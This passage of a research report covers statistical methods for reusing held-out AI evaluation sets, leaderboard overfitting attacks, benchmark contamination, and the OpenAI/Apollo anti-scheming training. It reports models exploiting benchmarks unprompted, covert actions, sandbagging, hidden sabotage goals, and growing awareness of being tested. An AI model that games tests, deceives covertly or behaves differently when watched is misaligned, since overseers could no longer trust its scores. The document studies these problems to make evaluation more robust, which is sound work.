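The 63% comes from adding up many small errors. With 10,000 attributes, about 500 pass the check in step 2 by luck. Each alone would predict only about 50.6% of the held-out labels correctly, but all 500 errors favour the analyst on these particular records, and together they add 13 points to the 50% expected by chance. A developer could get a similar result by trying hundreds of small changes to a system prompt on its held-out questions, keeping those that lowered the reading slightly, and testing the combination on the same questions.

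### How Thresholdout limits what the analyst learns

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the held-out set. The analyst can do anything with the training set but can consult the held-out set only through the algorithm. For each quantity the analyst asks about, such as the accuracy of a classifier, Thresholdout does the following:

1. It computes the quantity on the training set and on the held-out set.
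2. It compares the difference with a threshold, such as four percentage points, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the training figure. The analyst learns only that the two figures are close.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, the analyst has overfitted, meaning that the training figure reflects quirks of the training set. Thresholdout returns the held-out figure with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
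5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise gives the answers a property called differential privacy, which researchers first developed to protect people whose records are in a database. Removing or replacing any one record would barely change the probability of any answer. So an analyst learns almost nothing about individual records and cannot build a classifier around their quirks. Nothing the analyst does with the answers afterwards weakens this protection, but each noisy figure the algorithm releases weakens it a little, which is why there is a budget.

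When Dwork and colleagues repeated the experiment with Thresholdout, the analyst no longer overfitted to the held-out set. In a second version, they made 20 of the 10,000 attributes slightly informative, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

In theory, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided the number of times the analyst overfits stays below roughly the square of that size. But to guarantee 100 readings to within five points with 95% confidence, the theorem's formula requires more than five million held-out questions. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the constants in the proof for direct use, and their experiments used much less noise than the proof requires.

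An outside tester could use Thresholdout to help a developer during development. The developer would measure dishonesty on its own questions, and the tester would confirm or correct the figure. A gate only needs to guard against a held-out rate higher than the developer's, so the tester could respond only in that case, a variant that Dwork and colleagues allow for. The threshold has to suit the size of the test. With 1,000 questions in each set and a rate near 50%, the two measured rates for the same model would differ by more than four percentage points about 7% of the time, even without overfitting.

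### The Ladder and the attack it was built to stop

Machine learning competitions have the same problem. On Kaggle, which hosts such contests, participants download test examples without their labels and submit predicted labels. Kaggle scores the predictions on part of the test set for a public leaderboard and reserves the rest for the final ranking.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that raises a public score without any learning. Suppose every label is 0 or 1. The attacker submits many random lists of labels, keeps those that got at least half right, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. Each kept list is slightly better than chance on the scored labels, and the vote combines these advantages. With 1,000 scored labels, the final submission should get about 57% right using 100 random lists and about 71% using 1,000. It does no better than guessing on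 the labels that Kaggle holds back.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of them for the public leaderboard. The error in the public score grew rapidly with the number of submissions, and the attacker didn't need to know which labels were used for that score.

Their alternative, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set step. Otherwise it shows the old score. If the scores are error rates, the step is one percentage point and the previous best is 45%, a submission at 44.6% leaves the board at 45%. A submission at 43.7% changes it to 44%, because the Ladder also rounds to the nearest step.

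This works because a score can improve by a full step only a limited number of times, at most about 100 with one-point steps. Every other submission gets an answer the participant already had. There are therefore few enough possible sequences of answers that the error calculation can account for all of them. In the worst case, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows at least with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's error grows only with a power of the logarithm of that number.

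Like Thresholdout's, the Ladder's guarantee is weak for small tests. With 1,000 questions and 100 submissions, the bound on the error exceeds 30 points whatever step size is used. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) adds randomness to the Ladder, which makes the bound shrink faster as questions are added. Ten times as many questions reduce it by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 2.2 for the original. Hardt also shows that any further improvement in this rate would lead to better rates for the more general problem of scoring every submission accurately, where researchers had not managed such gains in recent years.

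The Ladder performed much better in practice than its guarantee. Under the simulated attack, its error was no larger than the luckiest random submission would produce. Blum and Hardt also applied it to 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the rankings hardly changed. That contest had shown little overfitting, so this result mainly indicates that the Ladder doesn't harm honest participants.

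### What a pass-or-fail gate reveals

A release gate can reveal less than either method, because the tester can report only "pass" or "fail". Suppose a developer submits models one at a time, learns nothing else, and stops at the first pass. Only a fail leads to another attempt, so the developer could have planned the whole sequence before the first test, with B to follow if A failed and C if B failed. The answers therefore do not help it fit any model to the questions.

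The ordinary calculation therefore applies. By Hoeffding's inequality, a model whose true rate is at or above the cutoff scores at least m below the cutoff on n independent questions with probability at most exp(−2nm²). The chance that at least one of k such models does so is at most k times as large, a step known as the union bound. If the total risk may be at most δ, then k × exp(−2nm²) = δ, which gives a margin of

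m = √(ln(k/δ)/(2n)).

With 1,000 questions and a 5% risk, the margin is 3.9 points for one attempt, 6.2 for 100 and 7.8 for 10,000. The 3.9 points are more than the 2.6 in the first section because Hoeffding's inequality holds for every cutoff and sample size, which makes it less precise. The exact binomial calculation gives about 5.3 points for 100 attempts.

The margin grows much faster if the developer continues after a pass, for instance by releasing one model and testing the next on the same questions. A pass and a fail can then lead to different next models, so there are two possible second models, four possible third models, and 2^k − 1 possible models in total over k attempts. Which of them the developer builds depends on the test questions, so the union bound has to cover them all. Replacing k with 2^k in the formula gives a margin of 19 points for 100 attempts.

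| Attempts on the same 1,000 questions | Margin if the developer stops at the first pass | Margin if it continues after passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 points | 3.9 points |
| 10 | 5.1 points | 7.0 points |
| 100 | 6.2 points | 19.0 points |
| 1,000 | 7.0 points | over 50 points |
| 10,000 | 7.8 points | over 50 points |

A margin of more than 50 points means that no model can pass a 50% cutoff.

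The larger margins guard against Blum and Hardt's attack, which needs to know only whether each score was better than one half. A 50% cutoff with no margin reveals almost exactly that. If 100 versions of a chatbot each lied on a different random half of all possible prompts, a developer that combined the passing versions by majority vote would measure a lying rate of about 43%, although the true rate was still 50%. This gap of about 7 points is well below 19 because the bound has to hold for every strategy, including better ones.

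A tester can also limit the number of passes. Dwork and colleagues analyse a scheme called SparseValidate, which answers any yes-or-no question about the held-out set until it has given a certain number of "yes" answers. The risk of an error is multiplied by the number of answer sequences that could have occurred. By the same counting, a developer that makes up to 100 attempts and stops at its fourth pass needs a margin of 9.5 points. Writing a new question set after every pass is simpler. Each set is then used on a single list of models, and the margin in the middle column is enough to keep the risk at 5% for each release.

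Many good models fail even with the smaller margins. With 100 attempts allowed, a model has to score 43.8% or lower to pass, which a model with a true rate of 45% does less than a quarter of the time. A longer test of about 2,540 questions brings the margin for 100 attempts back to 3.9 points, but a developer that continues after passes would need about 24,100 questions.

### What the calculation assumes

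The margins are valid only if the questions are independent. If the questions come in families, as in the first section's example, the margin for 100 attempts rises from 6.2 points to roughly 11.4.

The developer must also have no other source of information about the held-out set. This is hard to guarantee when an outside tester sends the questions through the developer's API, because the developer's servers receive every prompt. The tester then has to rely on the developer's promise not to read the logs or train on them.

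Finally, somebody has to count every attempt honestly, including tests by other teams at the same company. The Ladder also depends on honest counting. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), a participant with several accounts gets a separate series of answers from each one, and the test data needed to keep the error fixed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

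The developer can leave the number of attempts open, as with alpha spending in clinical trials, by giving attempt t a share 1/(t(t + 1)) of the total risk. These shares never add up to more than 1. The margin is then 4.3 points for the first attempt, 6.2 for the tenth and 7.8 for the hundredth.

### When the developer learns more than pass or fail

An exact score on 1,000 questions can take 1,001 values, so reporting it allows far more possible sequences of results than reporting only a pass or a fail. Ten attempts with exact scores require a margin of about 18 points, nearly as much as 100 pass-or-fail attempts when testing continues after passes. If the tester reports which questions the model lied on, a single earlier attempt raises the required margin above 50 points.

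*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) describes an attack on a cervical cancer screening contest that reported exact scores. The score depended on how confident each prediction was, so a contestant could give different examples different levels of confidence and work out from the score which labels were correct. The attack produced a perfect score and fourth place out of 848 in the contest's first stage, which Kaggle had designed mainly to let contestants see how they were doing.

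An honesty test is more likely to leak information through results by category, because developers want to know what to fix. Suppose a model must pass a gate in each of five categories of dishonesty, with 1,000 questions per category. If the tester reports only that the model failed overall, ten attempts need a margin of 5.1 points. If the tester also reports which categories the model failed, there are 31 possible failure reports instead of one, and the margin rises to about 13 points.

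Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, study this problem for leaderboards that rank models on several criteria. With a fixed number of criteria, the amount of test data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria grows at that same logarithmic rate, the data needed in the worst case grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

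They also attacked four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. They submitted thousands of random routers, programs that send each prompt to one of two existing models, and combined them by majority vote, much as Blum and Hardt had combined random labels. In one version, the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score. In the other, it revealed a router's task-by-task results if no earlier router had matched or beaten it on every task.

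With task-by-task results, the final router came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials, averaged over the four benchmarks. With overall records, this happened in 49% of trials. The difference was largest on HELM Lite, where the rates were 99% and 1%. These attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, far more than a developer would make at a release gate. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

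### How bad the worst case is

Some limits apply however the tester computes its answers. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, consider a tester that holds n records and answers questions about population averages, such as a model's dishonesty rate. The tester can accurately answer exponentially many questions if the analyst fixes them all in advance. But when each question may depend on earlier answers, no method that runs in a reasonable time can stay accurate for more than about n³ questions. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered this limit to about n², which matches what the best practical methods achieve. With 1,000 test questions as the records, the limit is on the order of a million queries, though the theorem doesn't specify the constant.

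In Hardt and Ullman's proof, an analyst reconstructs the tester's data. The analyst asks roughly n² questions whose answers identify one of the records, using a code that publishers can use to trace pirated copies of films. The analyst then leaves that record out of later questions and repeats the process until only a few records remain. At that point the analyst can easily ask something that the tester will get wrong. Encryption keeps the tester from seeing how each question applies to records outside its sample, so the result depends on the standard assumption that some encryption is too hard to break.

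Unlike an ordinary developer, this analyst knows everything about the population except which records the tester holds, and chooses every question to reveal those records. The union bounds for pass-or-fail gates are also pessimistic. They treat each possible history as a separate chance of a false pass, although most histories would lead a developer to similar models whose readings rise and fall together. They also assume that every candidate is bad. Overfitting on widely reused test sets has often been much smaller than these bounds allow.

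Blum and Hardt suggest this could be because researchers who consult a test set only to see whether a new model is clearly better than the last are in effect following the Ladder's rule. Allouah and Duchi's results weaken this explanation for benchmarks with many criteria, where far more models can count as the best at something.

### When a language model does the searching

The argument that honest developers do not attack their own tests is also less reassuring when software chooses the next candidate. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) studies language models that search for better programs while a fixed benchmark scores each attempt. It reports that frontier models wrote programs that exploited the benchmark even though nobody had prompted them to attack it.

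Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply the counting of histories to this kind of search. In their method, REUSE, a language model proposes up to eight changes to a system in each round. REUSE compares each changed system with the current one on a fixed evaluation set, using only the tasks where exactly one of the two succeeds. The language model is told which change was adopted, if any, but not the scores. The evidence required to adopt a change rises with the number of rounds and the number of changes already adopted, so that the chance of ever adopting a change that does not help stays below 5%.

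They tested REUSE on a system that classifies types of forest from map data, in 30 runs of 200 rounds each. They judged each adopted change on 50,000 examples that none of the methods could use. The table gives the results for an evaluation set of 2,000 examples.

| Rule for adopting a change | Changes adopted per run | Adopted changes that did not help, all 30 runs | True improvement in accuracy |
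|---|---|---|---|
| Best score in each round | 13.0 | 75 | 7.0 points |
| Separate 5% test for each change | 6.4 | 4 | 6.5 points |
| Bonferroni correction for all 1,600 comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.4 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.0 points |

Nearly a fifth of the changes adopted because they had the best score were useless or harmful, but the final system was as good as the one REUSE produced. Such mistakes may not matter much to a developer that only wants a better system, but they matter more at a release gate, where each false pass can put a bad model into use.

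The Bonferroni rule also adopted no bad changes, although it does not account for adaptive reuse. Adaptive reuse evidently added little risk in this task, as the pessimism of the bounds would suggest. REUSE's advantage over Bonferroni is harder to explain. If REUSE tests all eight changes in every round, Sun and colleagues' formula makes its test stricter than Bonferroni's from the first adopted change onwards (at most 0.002% per comparison, against 0.003%). Their method also allows one change to be chosen on other data before the evaluation set is consulted, which makes the correction much milder and may explain part of the gain. They have so far tried REUSE only on this classification task, and they list safety measures among future extensions.

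## Reused test sets: ImageNet, GSM8K and SWE-bench Verified

The margins in the previous section allow for the most harm that reusing a test could do. Researchers have studied how much harm it does in practice by writing new versions of old tests and giving both versions to the same models. The early results, from image recognition, showed much less harm than the theory had led people to fear. Later results for language models are more worrying, although reuse is only part of the reason.

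### Rebuilding ImageNet and CIFAR-10

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of photographs in which a model has to recognise the main object. Researchers had been comparing and tuning models on the same test images for almost ten years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They took images from the original sources and copied the original labelling procedure as closely as they could. The new sets had 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

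Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Chance cannot explain this, since chance error on 10,000 images is at most about one point either way.

The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than the older ones did. If the models had overfitted to the old images, the newest should have lost the most, because they came after the most years of tuning. On ImageNet, each extra point of accuracy on the original test set went with 1.1 extra points on the new set. On CIFAR-10, it went with 1.7. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

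Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably just harder. They tested this by building three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of images and removing the wrongly labelled ones. The versions differed in how many workers had agreed that an image matched its label. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test for the version meant to match the original level of agreement, and 2.1 points higher for the version with the most agreement.

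*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why the matched version was harder. Only about ten workers had checked each new image, so the agreement figures were noisy. The original images had already been selected for high agreement, while the new candidates were ordinary search results. When a candidate scored as well as an original image, chance was therefore more likely to have raised its score. The same regression toward the mean affects the best of 27 models. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, agreement averaged 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this bias left about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

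Some of those 3.6 points could still come from reuse. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison would miss overfitting that raised every model's score on the original test set by the same amount. Detecting it would require a second test set drawn at random from the same pool of images as the first, and they knew of none for ImageNet or CIFAR-10.

### A stable ranking and a fixed cutoff

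The stable ranking is reassuring for a researcher comparing two methods, but it does not help with a release gate, which compares a model's score with a fixed cutoff. The table gives some of Recht and colleagues' ImageNet results.

| Model | Accuracy on the original images | Accuracy on the new images | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
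| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

If a rule had required 75% accuracy, at least 30 models would have passed on the original images and none on the new ones. A 75% cutoff is meaningful only for a particular set of images, so neither result is wrong. A 50% cutoff on an honesty test likewise depends on the version of the test, which is why xAI's figures for the original and modified versions of MASK are hard to compare.

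A developer that had run enough models on both the old and new test sets could convert the cutoff from one to the other. In the ImageNet data, 75% on the original images corresponds to about 63% on the new ones. But the conversion would carry over any inflation that had affected all the old scores equally.

### Reuse in 120 Kaggle competitions

Kaggle's contests give a cleaner measurement of overfitting because Kaggle normally splits the test examples at random between the public leaderboard and the final ranking. A systematic gap between the two scores is therefore a sign of overfitting rather than harder questions.

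Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at 34 contests scored by plain accuracy. In most of these, the average gap was within two points, and it favoured the private score about as often as the public one. Five contests had larger gaps, which they attributed mainly to faulty splits or very small test sets. One had a public test set of 90 examples, and another used recordings from seven people.

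Overfitting would matter most among the best submissions. In an insurance contest with more than 24,000 submissions, the public scores of the top tenth were too high by about one point. In several of the largest contests, a more sensitive statistical check found unusual score gaps more often than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, though the gaps were small.

Individual teams can still do worse than the average. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on Higgs boson data in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to improve its public score. The team ranked first on the public leaderboard but eighth on the final one.

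Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting, ten times as many as xAI used for MASK. A one-point error that hardly matters in a contest can also decide whether a model passes a gate. Grok 4.1 Thinking was only one point below xAI's cutoff.

### Why reuse did so little harm

One explanation is that models tested on the same benchmark tend to be alike. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent.

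Testing a second, similar model adds little to the chance of an unusually good score, as with the near-copies among the 27 candidates. Mania and colleagues calculated how many models, chosen in advance, researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 images and still be 95% confident that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. The standard calculation, which ignores similarity, gives about 257,000 models. Accounting for the 85% agreement roughly quadruples that number.

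Mania and colleagues found the same pattern when software used earlier scores to choose the next model to try. The 20 highest-scoring models from one such search on CIFAR-10 agreed with each other on 97.6% of the images. Successive versions of one chatbot are probably similar too, although they leave open whether their finding holds outside image recognition.

Even the standard figure of 257,000 is reassuring mainly because the test is so large. An error of one point is more than five standard errors on 50,000 images, but less than two thirds of a standard error on an honesty test with 1,000 questions and a rate near 50%. Similarity between the candidates also doesn't reduce error from luck that they all share.

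### GSM1k: a new copy of an arithmetic test

Language models can also do well on an old test because the test questions, or close copies of them, were in their training data. This is called contamination. It can happen because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are available.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, looked for its effects on GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, had people write a new set, GSM1k, without using any language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team dropped any problem for which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 passed this and later checks.

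After the ImageNet experience, the obvious worry was that the new problems would be harder. Zhang and colleagues checked this in three ways:

- They gave people four old problems and one new one and asked them to find the new one. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing.
- People working against the clock solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones in 15 minutes (4.4 against 4.1 on average).
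- Two language models that were known to be free of GSM8K data did about equally well on both.

Some models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them in almost every version and size. With 1,205 problems, a gap of two or three points in a single model could be due to chance, so a consistent pattern across a family is better evidence than any one result. The leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop.

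Contamination explains only part of this. A model tends to assign higher probability to text it saw in training, so Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test problems. Models that assigned them higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was modest, at 0.36. One of the most overfitted models did not assign them especially high probability. The Llemma models showed hardly any drop, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

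Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have collected training data resembling GSM8K, or kept whichever checkpoint scored best on it. A developer can do either without training on a test question, so searching the training data for test questions would not be enough to rule out an inflated score.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software faults. Each task comes from a public Python project in which one programmer reported a problem and another fixed it. The model gets the report and the old code, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark and keeping 500. OpenAI also had a safety reason to want a good test, since *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes software engineering as a key part of one of the risk levels in the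 Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required details that the task description did not mention, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features outside the task description. The remaining faulty tasks had various other problems.

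The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, which are more likely to be faulty than the others. That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI did not audit 362 of the tasks.

The second problem was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required but the task description left out, and the software version that introduced it. If the model solved all 31 only because it had seen the answers, its score was about six percentage points too high.

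OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks that they could hardly have guessed. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from one fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task and its solution when given only the task's identifier. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI did not estimate how many tasks each had seen or how much this had raised their scores. The fixes are also part of popular public software, so a developer that carefully removed the benchmark from its training data could still have trained on the answers.

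Faulty tests make a model look less capable than it is, while contamination makes it look more capable. A safety rule based on the score could therefore err in either direction, and no one could tell which from the score alone.

### The replacement was faulty too

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has harder and longer tasks. In eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too, as described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate group of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation.

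These numbers imply that the best model passed many broken tasks. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 72.6%, so at least 7.7 points of the best model's 80.3% came from broken tasks. By the engineers' count, at least 14.4 points did. A model can pass a broken task innocently, for example by guessing an unstated requirement. But some tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice as often as the researchers working with agents did.

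The experts who selected SWE-bench Verified in 2024 had looked for these faults, with three people reviewing each task. A developer that sets a cutoff on an honesty test should expect some bad questions to get through a similar review. xAI's later change to MASK's treatment of role-play involves a comparable dispute over what the grader should count.

### Three problems with different remedies

Adaptive reuse, contamination and faulty questions can all make an old test misleading. Adaptive reuse happens when a company lets earlier results on the test shape its next model, but contamination can happen even if the company has never run the test.

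| Problem | How to detect it | What helps | What does not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive reuse | Compare scores on the old questions with scores on unused ones drawn from the same pool | More questions, less detailed results, a new set | Removing test questions from the training data |
| Contamination | Ask the model to complete or recite test material, or compare old questions with new ones | Secret questions, filtering of training data, a new set | A stricter margin for repeated attempts |
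| Faulty questions | Have experts check the questions, the grading and the model's replies | Correcting or removing the questions, then scoring older models again | Keeping the questions secret |

To reduce contamination, OpenAI recommends password-protecting public test files and adding canary strings, unusual sequences of characters that developers can search for to find the files and exclude them from training data. The strings work only if developers search for them, and a search misses copies from which somebody has removed the string.

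Secrecy makes faulty questions harder to find. OpenAI's engineers could inspect every task and compare it with the models' attempts. Outsiders cannot do that with a private honesty test, so whoever holds the questions has to pay for an independent review.

### Who holds the questions

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests of abstract reasoning, has one of the more elaborate systems for protecting its questions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes three sets of puzzles in the foundation's ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Anyone may train on the public set. During the annual competition, contestants see their scores on a "semi-private" set of 120 puzzles, but a private set of another 120 determines the final result. The foundation scores entries on the private set once, after the contest closes and only after teams have published their solutions (ARC Prize, 2025).

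The first of these sets is only semi-private because the company that hosts a commercial model receives the questions. ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to retain the data, but it acknowledges that some questions may leak over time, so it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

Zhang and colleagues had the same difficulty with GSM1k. They thought companies would probably not train on questions sent by outside testers, but kept a few finished problems in reserve in case they were wrong. If a model does much better on the exposed questions than on the reserved ones, a leak is likely. But a small reserve can reveal only a large leak. With 1,000 exposed questions, 100 in reserve and scores near 50%, a gap of less than about nine points could easily be due to chance.

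The best-known dispute over access concerns FrontierMath, a set of very difficult and mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions, but this became widely known only after the company announced a strong result for its o3 model in December 2024. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open about the arrangement. It said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was setting aside some that OpenAI had not seen. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a developer could keep such a promise and still use the problems to choose among models or decide what other training data to collect.

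Another approach is to have a program write new questions for every test, for example by changing the numbers in an arithmetic problem. No model will have seen those exact questions, but Zhang and colleagues point out that such programs produce variations on the same few problems and cover only a small part of the subject. An honesty test written this way would have many questions from each family, and the extra questions would add little information.

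| Question set | Who holds the questions | Who runs the test | What the developer learns | When the set is retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | ARC Prize, though a commercial model's host also receives them | ARC Prize | Its score, repeatedly during the contest | A new version replaces it after roughly a year |
| ARC-AGI-2, private | ARC Prize | ARC Prize, through Kaggle | One score, after the contest | When the contest moves to a new version |
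| GSM1k | Scale AI, though a commercial model's host also receives them | Scale AI | Its score | On publication, promised for June 2025 or once three unrelated open models reached 95% |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for most of the original problems | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for its own announcements | OpenAI could read most problems and solutions | No fixed date |
| Questions written by a program | Nobody before the test | Anyone with the program | Its score, and the templates if the program is public | Each question after one use |

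A small private set also gives a less precise score. With 120 independent questions and a 50% cutoff, the margin from the first section grows from 2.6 points to about 7.5.

### Replacing the questions without moving the cutoff

A gate that lasts for several releases occasionally needs new questions, but the ImageNet results show that even a careful copy of a test set can be 11 points harder than the original. The experiment that Recht and colleagues would have preferred suggests that the tester could avoid this by writing all the questions at the start, shuffling them and keeping most of them secret until they are needed.

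With 10,000 questions, for example, a tester could make ten sets of 1,000, use one for each release and then publish it. The sets would differ in difficulty only by chance, so a 50% cutoff would mean the same thing for the tenth release as for the first. The tester would have to keep each family of questions within a single set, or publishing one set would reveal much of the next. A leak would normally spoil only the set in use. The main drawbacks are the cost of writing so many questions in advance and the risk that some will go out of date. Any systematic fault in the questions would also affect all ten sets.

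### Why honesty tests may age differently

The gaps in this section all come from capability tests, which cover recognising objects, solving arithmetic problems and repairing software. They are a poor guide to how much reuse or contamination would raise a model's score on an honesty test.

Contamination can raise a model's score on a capability test by giving it answers it could not otherwise find. MASK usually tests facts the model can already state, so memorising them would not make it more honest. But a model could learn to answer such prompts truthfully, and it might then do the same with real users or only with prompts that look like the test.

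The leading models' good results on GSM1k are less reassuring for deception tests. Zhang and colleagues think those models did well on new problems mainly because they had become good enough at arithmetic not to need the old answers. There is no similar reason to expect a more capable model to be more honest on new questions.

A developer could measure the effect by running the same model on public questions and on held-out questions from the same pool. With 1,000 questions in each set and dishonesty rates near 50%, a rate at least 3.7 points lower on the public set would be hard to attribute to chance. Without such a comparison, readers cannot tell from xAI's MASK results whether its models had adapted to the public questions.

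## Training against the deception test: OpenAI and Apollo Research, 2025

A developer whose model fails a deception test can train it to behave better in the kind of situation where it lied. The score will usually improve. This may be because the model has become more honest in general, has learned to behave well only on prompts like those in its training, or has got better at recognising tests. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, ran a large experiment that shows how hard it is to tell which.

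### The anti-scheming training

The two organisations wanted to reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Nobody can observe a model's goals directly, so the organisations counted covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". Covert actions include the explicit lies that MASK counts, as well as secret sabotage and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities.

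The researchers trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, with a method called deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to recall written rules and reason about them before it acts. The first rule forbade covert actions and strategic deception. Other rules required the model to report violations, to treat doubtful cases as violations, and to refuse a task and alert a human if it could not comply with the rules. The researchers hoped a model reasoning from general rules would apply them in new situations.

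Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes the training tasks as a narrow set, all of which tempted the model to break a rule in secret. The test tasks were much more varied, with 26 evaluations and more than 180 environments (simulated settings in which a model works on a task), including software projects, corporate offices and games. Different researchers built the evaluations using different methods, and the evaluations tested for misconduct that the training did not cover, such as sabotage and sandbagging.

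| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after | Mentions of being tested before | Mentions of being tested after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

### What the held-out environments establish

A thirtyfold fall on tasks that other people wrote is good evidence that the models had not just memorised the right responses to the training tasks. It also shows that training on one kind of covert behaviour can reduce others. However, OpenAI and Apollo Research shared the training and test data with each other, so the people training the models had access to the test environments, even though the models had not seen them before.

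Like MASK, these tests put models under unusual pressure, so their results do not estimate how often a model deceives its users. OpenAI therefore also used Chat Deception, an internal test based on conversations that resemble real ChatGPT use. Some of these give the model an incentive to claim falsely that it has improved a user's code. Deception on this test fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a factor of about two. OpenAI warns against comparing this result directly with the others, because Chat Deception measures deception differently, and says that it does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller.

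With a 5% cutoff, the outcome of a release gate would depend on the test used. Both trained models would easily pass on the 26 evaluations, but a model with a 14.2% rate on Chat Deception would fail.

Some serious failures remained even on the 26 evaluations. The trained models sometimes took covert actions without considering the rules, and sometimes considered the rules and then broke them. In very rare cases, they invented new principles or badly misrepresented the real ones.

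Apollo Research also describes a test in which researchers trained o4-mini to want to sabotage its successor, then gave it the anti-scheming training. The hidden goal largely disappeared from the model's behaviour, but when the researchers probed harder, they still found cases where the model acted on it. A model can therefore get a very good average score while still having a known fault.

Later training can also undo some of the improvement. When the researchers trained o4-mini further on tasks such as coding, its covert-action rate rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. That is still far below the original 8.7%, but it means a release test has to come after the last round of training.

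### Evaluation awareness

The table also shows that both models more often mentioned being tested after the training. The researchers could count these mentions because the models write out their reasoning before they answer.

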